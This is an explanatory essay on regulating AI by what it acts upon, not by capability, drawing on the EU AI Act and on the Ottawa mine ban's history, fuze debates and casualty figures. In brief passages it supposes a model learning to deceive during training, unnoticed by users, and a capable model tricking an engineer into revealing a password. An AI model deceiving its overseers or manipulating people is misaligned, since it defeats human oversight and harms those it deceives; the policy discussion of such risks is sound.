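# Regulating AI by what it acts upon rather than by what it can do

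## What does it mean to regulate AI by what it acts upon?

Any law on artificial intelligence has to define which systems it covers. It can cover a system because of what the system can do, in which case a very capable model is covered even when nobody is using it. It can also cover a system because of what it acts upon, such as a job applicant, a power grid, a stock exchange or a soldier. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does some of each. Tristan Marcelin explains in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, that the act sorts AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

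A *target-based rule* applies because of the person, object or system that an AI acts upon. For example, the rule "No AI may open the gates of a dam" covers any AI that can move the gates, whether it is a large language model or a forty-line control program. A *capability-based rule* applies because of what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is used on. A law that required developers to test every model able to find serious software flaws would be capability-based, and it would cover such a model even if it were only ever used to summarise meeting minutes.

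Capability is hard to measure, particularly before training has finished, so legislators tend to use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, and that officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a capability-based rule begins to apply, whether regulators measure that ability directly or presume it from compute.

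The proxy has become worse since then. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They would rather regulate the company, because they think some dangers aren't tied to a particular model or use. For example, a firm may guard its algorithmic secrets badly or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards broadly capable AI.

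A rule can also attach to the purpose an AI is used for, which is easy to confuse with its target. "No AI control of a dam" names a target, while "no AI for sabotage" names a purpose. An AI that opens a dam's gates to relieve a flood breaks the first rule even though nobody meant any harm, and an AI that wrecks a rival's factory by corrupting its orders breaks only the second. A breach of the dam rule is easier to prove, because an inspector can check whether a controller is connected to the gates, whereas a purpose may be known only to the person who holds it or, at best, recorded in their paperwork.

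The AI Act relies on how the provider documents a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Even so, what the system acts upon, its target, often determines whether a rule applies. One can test how far a rule depends on the target by keeping the task the same and changing the target. The rule is target-based to the extent that this changes whether it applies.

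Credit scoring is about the clearest example in existing law. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons is a *high-risk system*, meaning that strict duties apply to it because of the area in which people use it. A system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk unless its provider also intends it to evaluate individuals' personal finances. Both systems perform the same task, and their software might be nearly the same. The Commission even excludes assessments of an owner who personally backs a company loan, on the ground that the company is the main beneficiary.

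Classifying AI by what it acts upon also helps with cases that other schemes classify differently. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sorts the causes of AI risk into how a system is made, what it is for and what it can do, and puts the ability to make decisions with legal effects in the last group. That seems slightly off, because a classifier that rejects loan applications may be no more capable than one that rejects spam. The loan classifier differs mostly in that a person's legal position depends on its output.

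### Bans, human control and extra duties

Target-based rules come in three strengths, the strongest of which is a ban. In *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note from the British weapons-policy group Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that autonomous weapons used in war should not target people at all. These weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A weaker rule requires human control. It might let an AI propose a valve setting, as long as an operator approves it before anything moves. The weakest rules impose extra duties, such as testing the system before sale and keeping records of what it does.

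High-risk status under the AI Act imposes duties on a system's provider, who must make sure the system performs accurately and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission states explicitly that this status does not prohibit the system. Human oversight is one of the requirements, but a provider cannot leave the high-risk class simply by adding a person to review the output, because in the Commission's view a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

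How carefully legislators must define a rule's scope depends partly on how strict the rule is. An overly broad ban deprives people of something useful altogether, while an overly broad testing duty takes time and money, which can add up. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, banking, housing and similar services, and it defined "decision" very broadly. An employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post.

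### Four acts and a small model

A general-purpose AI agent is a model with software tools that let it carry out tasks by itself. Suppose that in one morning such an agent drafts an email, ranks forty job applicants, adjusts a valve at a water-treatment plant and places orders on a stock exchange. Suppose also that its training compute is above the legal threshold.

A capability-based rule treats the four acts alike. The developer's duties, perhaps a safety plan and a round of tests, apply to the model as a whole, and disconnecting the agent from the water plant doesn't change them. This makes sense for dangers that lie in the model, such as a tendency to deceive its operators, which would be a problem in all four jobs, but less sense for dangers that depend on the job. The email might contain an invented fact, the ranking might discriminate, the valve might poison people and the orders might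 disturb a market, and a single test of the model is unlikely to reveal much about all four. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues along similar lines that general-purpose uses share few features beyond technical ones such as compute, so rules for the model are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

A target-based rule treats these acts differently. The AI Act's *Annex III*, the list of sensitive areas that can make a system high-risk, includes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the ranking. It also includes safety components in the water supply. It does not list drafting an email or trading on an exchange. Trading's absence from the list does not mean it is harmless, and a legislature worried about AI in markets could add it to such a list or address it in financial law.

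The annex covers only safety components, so the valve might not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI sensor that monitors water pressure is in scope, but a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not, because it does not directly control safety functions. A valve that keeps disinfectant within safe limits would presumably count, while one that only reduces the plant's electricity bill might not. So even this rule depends on both what a system acts upon and what function it serves.

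The agent is harder to classify because providers have to classify a system before they sell it, when nobody has yet chosen a target. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A customer might therefore buy a high-risk system and only use it to draft emails. For general-purpose products, a target-based rule can cover the whole system, much as a capability-based rule would. How far regulators will press this is still unclear, because the guidelines are a non-binding draft and the duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027.

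A small neural network that a contractor trained in an afternoon on one plant's sensor readings could take the agent's place. It cannot write a sentence and falls below every capability threshold, but it can still send the wrong dose of chlorine to a town. Only the target-based rule covers it. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare large pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 mph with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are plainly more dangerous. The analogy works well for the valve controller but less well for the agent, because a truck does not move itself from one road to another, and an agent with enough access might move itself between systems. Frazier and Reddie would still keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

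With Annex III as the list of targets, the cases fall out like this:

| | Acts on a listed target | Acts on no listed target |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the capability threshold** | General-purpose agent ranks applicants or adjusts a safety valve: both rules apply | General-purpose agent drafts an email or places exchange orders: only the capability-based rule applies |
| **Below the capability threshold** | Small valve-control model: only the target-based rule applies | Small spam filter: neither rule applies |

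Which column an example falls in depends on the annex, a list that legislators wrote and can change. If they added financial markets to it, the exchange orders would move to the left column. The email is harder to move, because a capable model could write a message that tricks an engineer into giving up a password without acting on anything in the annex.

### The comparison with land mines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention is the natural comparison because it divides a single technology by what it acts upon. It bans anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them, and leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful, even though these generally hold far more explosive. Mines also resemble autonomous systems more than most weapons do, because they go off without anyone deciding at that moment that they should. Brehm also cites the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers as precedents.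 Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the mine treaty as a model from early on, as *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) recounts. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, think this was a mistake, because a strategy modelled on earlier disarmament successes does not fit the specifics of autonomous weapons. They may be right about the campaign, but the treaty also provides nearly three decades of evidence on a separate question, whether a distinction between targets holds once governments have adopted it.

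Whether such a line could work for AI depends partly on whether legislators can define the class. Schuett wants a legal definition to be precise and practicable, and to cover neither too much nor too little. In Schuett's assessment, definitions by application do well on precision, but they can leave out systems that need regulation, and they look less useful as AI becomes more general. It also depends on whether anyone can keep a system inside the class for which the law permits it. A mine has one trigger and stays where soldiers put it, while an agent can gain access to a water plant through a software update. The Commission has anticipated part of this problem and would assess linked AI agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so that a provider cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into parts.

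Under the AI Act, the provider first assesses its own system's compliance, and market surveillance authorities supervise. Some harms may fall outside the regulated class altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worry about use-based rules is that a model may learn to deceive during training, before it has any users, and that later users will have little chance of noticing. Wang and colleagues prefer rules about applications and consequences, but they accept technical criteria such as compute when other rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. One of their main examples is the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

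## How does the mine ban treaty separate mines meant for people from mines meant for vehicles?

Article 2 of the Ottawa Convention (1997) defines a "mine" as a munition for placing under, on or near the ground that explodes because a person or a vehicle is there, comes close or touches it. An *anti-personnel mine* is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will also incapacitate, injure or kill somebody. The article does not define anti-vehicle mines separately. They are the mines that are not anti-personnel, so a government deciding whether it may keep a mine has to work out whether the mine is anti-personnel.

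"Exploded by" refers to what triggers the mine, not whom it harms. A mine that goes off under a bus and kills thirty passengers is an anti-vehicle mine, because the bus set it off. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were members of the Red Cross delegation to the treaty talks, explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the definition covers devices that throw fragments in one direction when someone walks into a tripwire. The same device falls outside the definition if a soldier watches the road and fires it by hand. "Person" includes soldiers. Australia proposed an exemption for mines that could harm only combatants, but the other negotiators rejected it, partly because they did not believe any such mine existed.

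The phrase "designed to" is harder to interpret, and most of the later dispute is about it. It could refer to what the maker intended or to what the maker built, and these differ when a mine intended for tanks has a trigger that a child could also move.

Under an exemption in Article 2, a mine for vehicles does not become anti-personnel merely because it has an *anti-handling device*, a part that sets off the mine when someone tampers with it. Armies use these devices to stop the enemy clearing a minefield by hand. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) lists the American M-5, which fits the M-15 and M-19 anti-tank mines and fires when someone lifts about 2.25 kg of pressure off it. A soldier who lifts the mine sets it off and probably dies, but it still counts as an anti-vehicle mine under Article 2.

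The exemption covers an anti-handling device only if it is "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine" and activates when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. A mine with such a device is not anti-personnel "as a result of being so equipped", but it is still anti-personnel if its main trigger makes it so.

### What the drafters changed

The older definition came from Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1996 agreement that restricts mines without banning them. It covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. According to Maslen and Herby, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that a government would claim some other "primary" purpose for a munition that was clearly an anti-personnel mine. For example, an army could string a tripwire across a farm track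 and claim that the mine was designed primarily for trucks.

Austria's first draft of the new treaty kept the word "primarily", and governments split about evenly over it when they met in Vienna in February 1997. Austria took the word out the following month. Sweden and the United Kingdom worried that the treaty would then not match Amended Protocol II, but the final conference in Oslo that September left the word out.

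The same Austrian draft that removed the word "primarily", which could excuse a great many mines, added the exemption for anti-handling devices. The exemption's wording follows a 1996 statement in which Germany and more than twenty other delegations explained what they took "primarily" to mean, and it covers the one case they used in that explanation.

The exemption for vehicle mines with anti-handling devices also had a loophole. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the exemption "the major weakness in the treaty" because it believed that many of these mines could work like anti-personnel mines. At Oslo, the draft still defined an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine. The United Kingdom proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have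 widened the exemption. A device that fired when a farmer's foot knocked the mine would then have counted as an anti-handling device, so the mine would have stayed lawful.

Norway proposed adding the word "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (for the Organisation of African Unity) supported Norway, while Sweden supported the British text, according to a history of the talks that Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation, wrote for Human Rights Watch. The United Kingdom asked for time and accepted the word the next day. Norway's supporters wanted the word to establish that a vehicle mine is anti-personnel, and therefore banned, if an innocent act sets off its anti-handling device.

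Goose adds that on 8 September Australia asked the conference to recognise a clear consensus that anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were prohibited, and that no delegation objected. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Goose was a campaigner with a stake in that reading and delegates stay silent for many reasons. Maslen and Herby similarly report that the negotiators accepted that the ban covers improvised explosives if they function as anti-personnel mines.

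### Design or function

None of this clearly settled whether the treaty bans an anti-vehicle mine with a *sensitive fuze*, a main trigger that a person can also set off. A tripwire fires the mine when pulled, a breakwire when snapped or crushed, and a tilt rod, an upright mast above the mine, when pushed over. The ICBL argued in 2003 that these fuzes do not protect the mine, so the exemption cannot cover them. That seems right, but the answer still depends on what "designed to" means. The phrase could set a *design test*, based on what the maker meant the mine to act upon, or a *function test*, based on what will set it off in practice.

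The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collects what governments had said by May of that year. It lists 22 states that considered such mines covered by the treaty and six (the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom) that did not, or that wanted to discuss the matter elsewhere. Some of these positions were less firm than the counts imply. Croatia is among the 22, although it had only said it was "prepared to discuss" tilt rods, and Japan and Sweden mostly preferred to deal with the issue under the CCW.

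The ICBL's monitoring project gave a different count in the same month. Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) puts 24 states on one side and four on the other. Most parties had said nothing. A year earlier, Landmine Monitor's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005) found views or national practice from only 27 of the 144 parties. The 2005 report listed Germany among the states that classify a mine by its design, but by November 2005 the German foreign office was writing that vehicle mines a person could set off by accident were prohibited.

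In 2003, Norway defended the function test to the other parties by citing the drafting history. The negotiators had deliberately dropped the word "primarily" to cover mines that function as anti-personnel mines as well as those whose main purpose is to be one. Norway therefore argued that a mine's name and its main use against vehicles make no difference. New Zealand argued from the treaty's aim. It conceded in 2004 that the design argument "may have a literal basis", but thought a strict reading would let governments lay extremely sensitive vehicle mines and defend them as designed for vehicles. The ICRC added that the design test produces an absurd result, because it forbids maiming a person with a small charge but permits doing so with a much larger one.

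The United Kingdom gave the best reply, arguing that "designed to" does not mean "capable of" or "function as". A ban on anything a person is capable of setting off might cover every mine, and perhaps every munition, since almost anything can go off in rare circumstances. The United Kingdom considered "function as" too vague to base a legal interpretation on. France went further and held that defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design runs counter to international law. This seems too strong, because the treaty's preamble invokes the rule against weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury, which is hard to apply without looking at effects.

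The two sides were closer than this suggests. The United Kingdom accepted that the Ottawa definition was broader than the older one, and that the treaty prohibits any mine designed even partly for a person to detonate. France agreed that governments must not keep real anti-personnel mines under another name. They still disagreed about mines whose makers wanted only vehicles to set them off but knew that people would too.

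On that case, the ICRC reads the text better. It argued that "design" means neither intent nor label, and that if a person can easily detonate a mine, "this is the result of its design". A tripwire responds to a light pull because an engineer made it that way. The word "easily" also partly addresses the British worry about freak accidents. But "easily" does not appear in Article 2, and someone still has to decide how easily a person must be able to detonate a mine for the ban to apply, so the complaint about vagueness still holds, though less strongly.

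The United Kingdom also said that nobody had shown that anti-tank mines with sensitive fuzes cause a significant humanitarian problem. This concerns the urgency of the issue more than the meaning of the treaty's wording. A United Nations mine-action group partly answered the point in 2004, saying that clearance teams cannot use dogs where vehicle mines have tripwires, breakwires or tilt rods, which makes the work slower and more dangerous.

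The EU's AI Act relies on intended purpose, so it leans towards a design test. New Zealand's worry applies to the Act too, because the provider writes the description of that purpose and would benefit from keeping it narrow.

### The search for a measurable line

A numerical limit on how sensitive vehicle mines could be would have let governments avoid much of this argument. In March 2001 the ICRC invited government and technical experts to Geneva to look for one. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) notes that some pressure-operated vehicle mines went off at 10 to 50 kg, so one person's weight could easily set them off. Some of the experts strongly recommended a minimum of 150 kg.

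The report includes a calculation that supports a threshold of roughly 150 kg. The lightest military transport is a dispatch rider on a motorbike. In this estimate, a soldier with a weapon and kit weighs about 75 kg and the motorbike adds 100 to 150 kg, for a total of 175 to 225 kg. A 150 kg threshold is below that range and twice the weight of the soldier.

Some participants objected to using a pressure threshold. The pressure needed to set off a mine in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure. Some reconnaissance vehicles also exert less pressure on soft ground than a person does, and armies might build more of them if they knew the threshold. The Rhodesian "Pookie" had a ground pressure of only 2.5 kg. Other participants thought it very unlikely that anyone would rebuild a whole transport fleet to stay below a mine's threshold, which seems a fair answer.

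A more practical problem is that mines can become more sensitive with age. Landmine Monitor cites German research on the DM-21, a mine with a standard threshold of 180 kg. Its old detonators had corroded, so it could go off at lower pressures. A mine can therefore pass the test at the factory and fail it years later, even if no one has altered it.

The 150 kg threshold would also have covered mines that were not obviously anti-personnel weapons in disguise. In Human Rights Watch's 2002 list of reported stockpiles, Bulgaria's TM-57 fires from 120 kg and Brazil's AE T1 from 60 to 140 kg. Brazil was one of the governments arguing for a broad reading of the ban. An alternative is to measure area as well as weight. The experts described a hydraulic fuze that needs 150 to 200 kg spread over 300 mm, so a heavy person standing on one spot would not set it off.

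For wires and rods the experts had no threshold to offer, and their advice was to stop relying on them:

- A tripwire fires at a pull of 1 to 4 kg. Several experts thought that it should never be a vehicle mine's only fuze and that a mine with nothing else should count as anti-personnel.
- A person can easily set off a breakwire, so it should work only in combination with another fuze that can tell people from vehicles.
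- A tilt rod fires at 1.5 to 21 kg, depending on the model. It lets a mine attack the full width of a tank instead of only the tracks, so it has a real military use. Several experts could not see how to keep that use while preventing accidental activation by a person, and suggested replacing rods with fuzes that use multiple sensors.

These were the views of "some" or "several" participants, and the meeting could not bind governments. The meeting had even less success with anti-handling devices. Several experts thought it would be technically difficult to distinguish an accidental knock from an attempt to clear the mine. This is a problem for Norway's word "intentionally", which makes a mine's legal status depend on what a person meant to do, because a mercury switch responds only to tilt.

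Zambia wrote much of this into national law in 2003. Its statute starts with the treaty's definition and adds any other mine that "is designed to be or can be detonated by" a tripwire or breakwire, a weight under 150 kg, or a sensitive fuze or anti-handling device that a person can activate unintentionally. The words "can be" make this a test of how the mine functions, and the list gives inspectors specific features to check. A final clause covers any other device that performs like an anti-personnel mine.

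### One mine under several tests

The M-15 is an American anti-tank mine that several parties to the treaty, including Chile, Jordan and Norway, reportedly held in 2002. On its pressure plate it needs 158 to 338 kg. With a tilt rod it needs 1.7 kg, so somebody walking through tall grass could set it off. The rod is the mine's trigger and doesn't protect it from tampering, so the exemption for anti-handling devices is no help. The tests then give these results:

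| Test | M-15 with pressure plate only | M-15 with tilt rod |
|---|---|---|
| "Primarily designed" (Amended Protocol II) | Not anti-personnel | Not anti-personnel |
| Design test (France) | Not anti-personnel | Not anti-personnel |
| Function test (Norway, Canada) | Not anti-personnel | Anti-personnel |
| 150 kg minimum for pressure fuzes | Passes | No clear answer, because the figure concerns pressure fuzes |
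| Zambia's statute | Not anti-personnel | Anti-personnel, as a sensitive fuze |

The British version of the design test would probably allow the tilt rod as well, unless someone could show that the designers wanted people to set it off. But as a matter of policy, the United Kingdom had already called tilt rods, tripwires and breakwires unacceptable on anti-tank mines.

The rod is also removable. Slovenia supported the function test but kept its 8,228 mines of a similar type, the TMRP-6, with both kinds of fuze. According to the manual, soldiers normally rely on pressure and attach the rod in exceptional cases, when they expect tanks. Under a function test, the same mine could be lawful without the rod and unlawful once soldiers attach it, and an inspector at the depot might not be able to tell whether they would.

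Canada, France, Mali and the United Kingdom all removed tilt rods from their inventories, although they disagreed about whether the treaty required it. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service. By 2006, Landmine Monitor reported apparent agreement that a mine with a tripwire, breakwire or tilt rod as its only trigger should count as anti-personnel. The Czech Republic was an exception, and a Czech company had offered tripwire mines for sale. There was less agreement on other fuzes. Italy destroyed its MUSPA and MIFF mines, while Germany did not classify them as anti-personnel and still had its own in 2005.

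### The American mixed systems

The United States had a different problem at Oslo because the draft treaty allowed the anti-tank mines in its *mixed systems* but banned the anti-personnel mines. These systems scatter both kinds from the same container, so that enemy soldiers cannot simply walk in and clear a path for their tanks. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used an air-dropped version called Gator to protect their flanks.

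Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that the American negotiators tried to bring the whole container under the exemption by proposing that an anti-personnel mine count as an anti-handling device if it was "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegations asked what "near" meant, and one negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The draft definition required a device to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or underneath it, which excluded a separate mine lying a few metres away.

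The White House also used the new label in *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions*, a fact sheet dated 17 September 1997, which describes anti-tank systems with "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices". A few lines later, the fact sheet gives the reliability record of the "32,000 APL tested", using the standard abbreviation for anti-personnel landmines. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy* points out that the military had classified these munitions as anti-personnel mines when it acquired them, and still called them that in its manuals.

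The United States had a serious argument for the relabelling. Its mines destroyed themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that failed, their batteries ran out. Only one of the 32,000 had missed its time, by an hour. The American delegation therefore argued that mixed systems were less dangerous to civilians than the anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices that other countries could keep. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) complained that the exception for anti-tank mines was "written in such a way that doesn't cover ours".

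This complaint has some force, because a mine that goes dead within weeks may well injure fewer civilians than one that stays live for decades. But Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine by who can set it off, and self-destruction changes only how long the mine is dangerous. A rule that sorts weapons by target will sometimes ban the safer of two weapons, which is a real drawback of such a simple rule.

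Canada and Norway answered at Oslo that the comparison was wrong, because the treaty did not permit anti-tank mines that exploded from an innocent act. Human Rights Watch later called Clinton's complaint a fallacy for the same reason, but acknowledged that the parties had yet to clarify which acts counted as intentional or which devices were lawful. The rebuttal therefore relied on a distinction between intentional and innocent acts that the experts in Geneva would be unable to turn into a technical standard. Supporters of the treaty also did not want to open loopholes. *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited analysts who said that supporters were reluctant to exempt an expensive American weapon while forbidding poor countries the cheap ones they could make themselves.

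The United States withdrew from the conference on its last working day and did not sign. The American government soon dropped the label itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Humanitarian Demining* summarises a May 1998 letter to Senator Patrick Leahy in which the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, set out a new policy. The administration promised to search for alternatives to the "anti-personnel submunitions" in mixed systems, and to sign the treaty by 2006 if the search succeeded. It also promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, except for those in mixed systems.

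## What did the mine ban achieve, and what happened with the mines it left out?

The mine ban treaty took effect on 1 March 1999 and grew to 166 members in 2025, when the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. Five countries then left. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, bringing the number to 162, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. A member has four years to destroy its stockpile of anti-personnel mines and ten years to clear its mined land.

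The destruction of stockpiles is the ban's clearest success. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. About 38 million had already been destroyed by late 2006, according to Boese's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought*. Some governments would probably have scrapped old mines anyway, but destroyed mines can't be laid, so this result depends less than the others on how later wars went. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold stocks.

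Clearing land has gone more slowly. ICBL-CMC (2025), the joint body of the ICBL and the campaign against cluster munitions, counts 31 treaty members that have cleared all their anti-personnel mines since 1999, most recently Oman. Croatia has since finished too, after nearly 30 years of work. Of the 32 members that still had a clearance deadline in 2025, 26 had been working towards it for two decades or more.

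Members released 1,114.82 km² of suspect land in 2024, but 80% of that came from non-technical survey, in which investigators collect information and conclude that an area is safe without anyone digging up a mine. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports the latest Landmine Monitor's estimate that 22 member countries cleared 388.3 km² in 2025, 18% less than the year before. A separate count, summarised in MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), is much lower, at 163 km² and 115,000 anti-personnel mines, but it also fell.

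### Casualties

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was somewhat worse than an average year under the treaty. The annual figure varies widely, and fell from 7,093 in 2020 to 4,709 in 2022.

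This looks like a poor result for a ban that is more than a quarter of a century old. But the total also covers weapons that the treaty does not ban and countries that never joined it. International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) divides the 6,279 casualties of 2024 by device:

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share | Does the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% | In most cases |
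| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% | Yes |
| Other explosive remnants of war | 1,431 | 23% | No |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% | Unclear |
| Unidentified mine or remnant | 255 | 4% | Unclear |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 3% | No |
| Cluster munition remnants | 58 | 1% | No, a separate treaty covers them |

Explosive remnants of war are shells, grenades, bombs and similar munitions that failed to explode or that armies left behind. Together with cluster munition remnants, they caused almost a quarter of the casualties, none of which the mine ban would have prevented even if everyone had obeyed it. Children are especially at risk, partly because they mistake remnants for toys.

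The Monitor uses "improvised mine" for any homemade device that its victim sets off. A person can trigger most of them, which makes them anti-personnel mines under the treaty. But investigators usually cannot tell after an explosion how sensitive the trigger was, so some of the 2,077 may belong with the anti-vehicle mines. Improvised mines are the main cause of casualties in Mali, Nigeria and Burkina Faso, all members of the treaty. The treaty has done less to stop armed groups from building mines than to stop armies from buying them.

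Factory-made anti-personnel mines are the better test of the ban, and for some years the casualty figures were encouraging. These mines caused 439 casualties in 2020 and 414 in 2021, about 7% of the 2021 total. By 2024 the number had more than tripled, to the highest since 2011.

The recent rise in the overall total comes almost entirely from two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar and Syria. Together they had 1,379 casualties in 2022 and 3,493 in 2025, going by the country figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties in the rest of the world rose only from 3,330 to 3,436. In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are both laying mines. In Syria, people are returning home after the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, often to contaminated land.

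The difference in casualties between members and non-members is weak evidence of what the treaty achieved. In 2024 the 36 affected members had 46% of the casualties, and 15 countries outside the treaty had nearly all the rest. A government that expects to need mines is less likely to join, so the two groups would probably have differed without the treaty. Old mines also affect the comparison, because a country that joined in 1999 and never laid another mine can still have casualties from the ones already in its soil.

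Funding also affects the figures. The United States froze funding for the whole mine-clearance sector in 2025, according to the Monitor's funding researcher, Ruth Bottomley (UN News, 2025). Total spending still rose by around 5% that year, to $1.1 billion, but it is unevenly spread. Ukraine received a third of all international funding in 2024, while Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger received little or nothing.

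Casualty counts also vary by source. The Monitor's preliminary figure for Myanmar in 2025 was 745, based on UNICEF data alone, and its final figure, based on several sources, was 1,891. In Nigeria, the government's count may be too high. It reported 577 casualties from anti-personnel mines in 2025, but a third of the incidents in matching United Nations data were airstrikes and artillery fire. The Monitor's preliminary count for Nigeria was 296, which it describes as a conservative minimum.

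The casualty figures cannot show how many people the ban has saved, because that depends on how many mines armies would have laid without it. According to the figures, most of the remaining harm comes from countries that never joined, armed groups and unexploded ordnance.

### The attempt to restrict anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, subject to the restrictions in Amended Protocol II. In 2001 the United States and Denmark proposed a separate protocol to the CCW to restrict them further, and 29 other governments eventually co-sponsored it.

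The proposal would have restricted the use and export of anti-vehicle mines without banning them as a class. Armies could have kept using whatever mines they had within a marked perimeter, but anywhere else the mines had to be detectable by deminers and destroy or deactivate themselves after a time. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the proposed standard for detection was metal equivalent to 8 grams of iron, enough for a metal detector to find.

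These rules depend on how easily someone can find a mine and how long it stays dangerous, rather than on what sets it off. The United States had argued along similar lines at Oslo, where it sought more lenient treatment for mines that destroyed themselves, and lost. Its position was therefore fairly consistent, and it also suited the American army, which already owned such mines.

Russia and China were the main obstacles to an agreement. By November 2005 the sponsors had softened their proposal, which had originally banned undetectable mines completely, to allow them inside marked areas. Boese's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* reports that the two governments still called an agreement "premature". China said the technical changes were too difficult and expensive. Russia doubted that anti-vehicle mines threatened civilians much, and the sponsors had trouble answering because nobody had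 a good count of the victims.

The talks ended at a conference in Geneva in November 2006. The CCW works by consensus, so opposition from Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia blocked the protocol. Pakistan said it needed undetectable, long-lasting mines for its security. DefenceTalk reported in its coverage of the conference that in March 2006 an anti-vehicle mine in Pakistan had killed 28 members of a wedding party riding in a trailer pulled by a tractor.

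The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) contains the closing statements. Austria regretted the failure "after five years of intensive work", and China wanted a solution that also took account of "national security imperatives". Australia, Denmark and the United States announced a voluntary declaration containing the proposal's main points, and 22 other governments had joined them by the end of the conference. The declaration did not bind the five opponents or any armed group. Leaving out armed groups matters because they are less likely than armies to record where they lay anti-vehicle mines, according to a meeting report from GICHD (2016), a demining centre in Geneva.

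Nineteen years later, discussions on anti-vehicle mines had made little progress. In a paper for the CCW's members, ICRC (2025) called the harm from these mines "well documented", urged those who use them to do much more to protect civilians, and supported calls for "focused discussions".

### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. These were the first withdrawals. The governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). All five are on or near Russia's border, and Russia is free to use anti-personnel mines because it never joined.

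In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation during the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war. The other members rejected the move in December. The Monitor has found increasing signs that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines, though the scale is unclear. The United States supplied Ukraine with some in late 2024.

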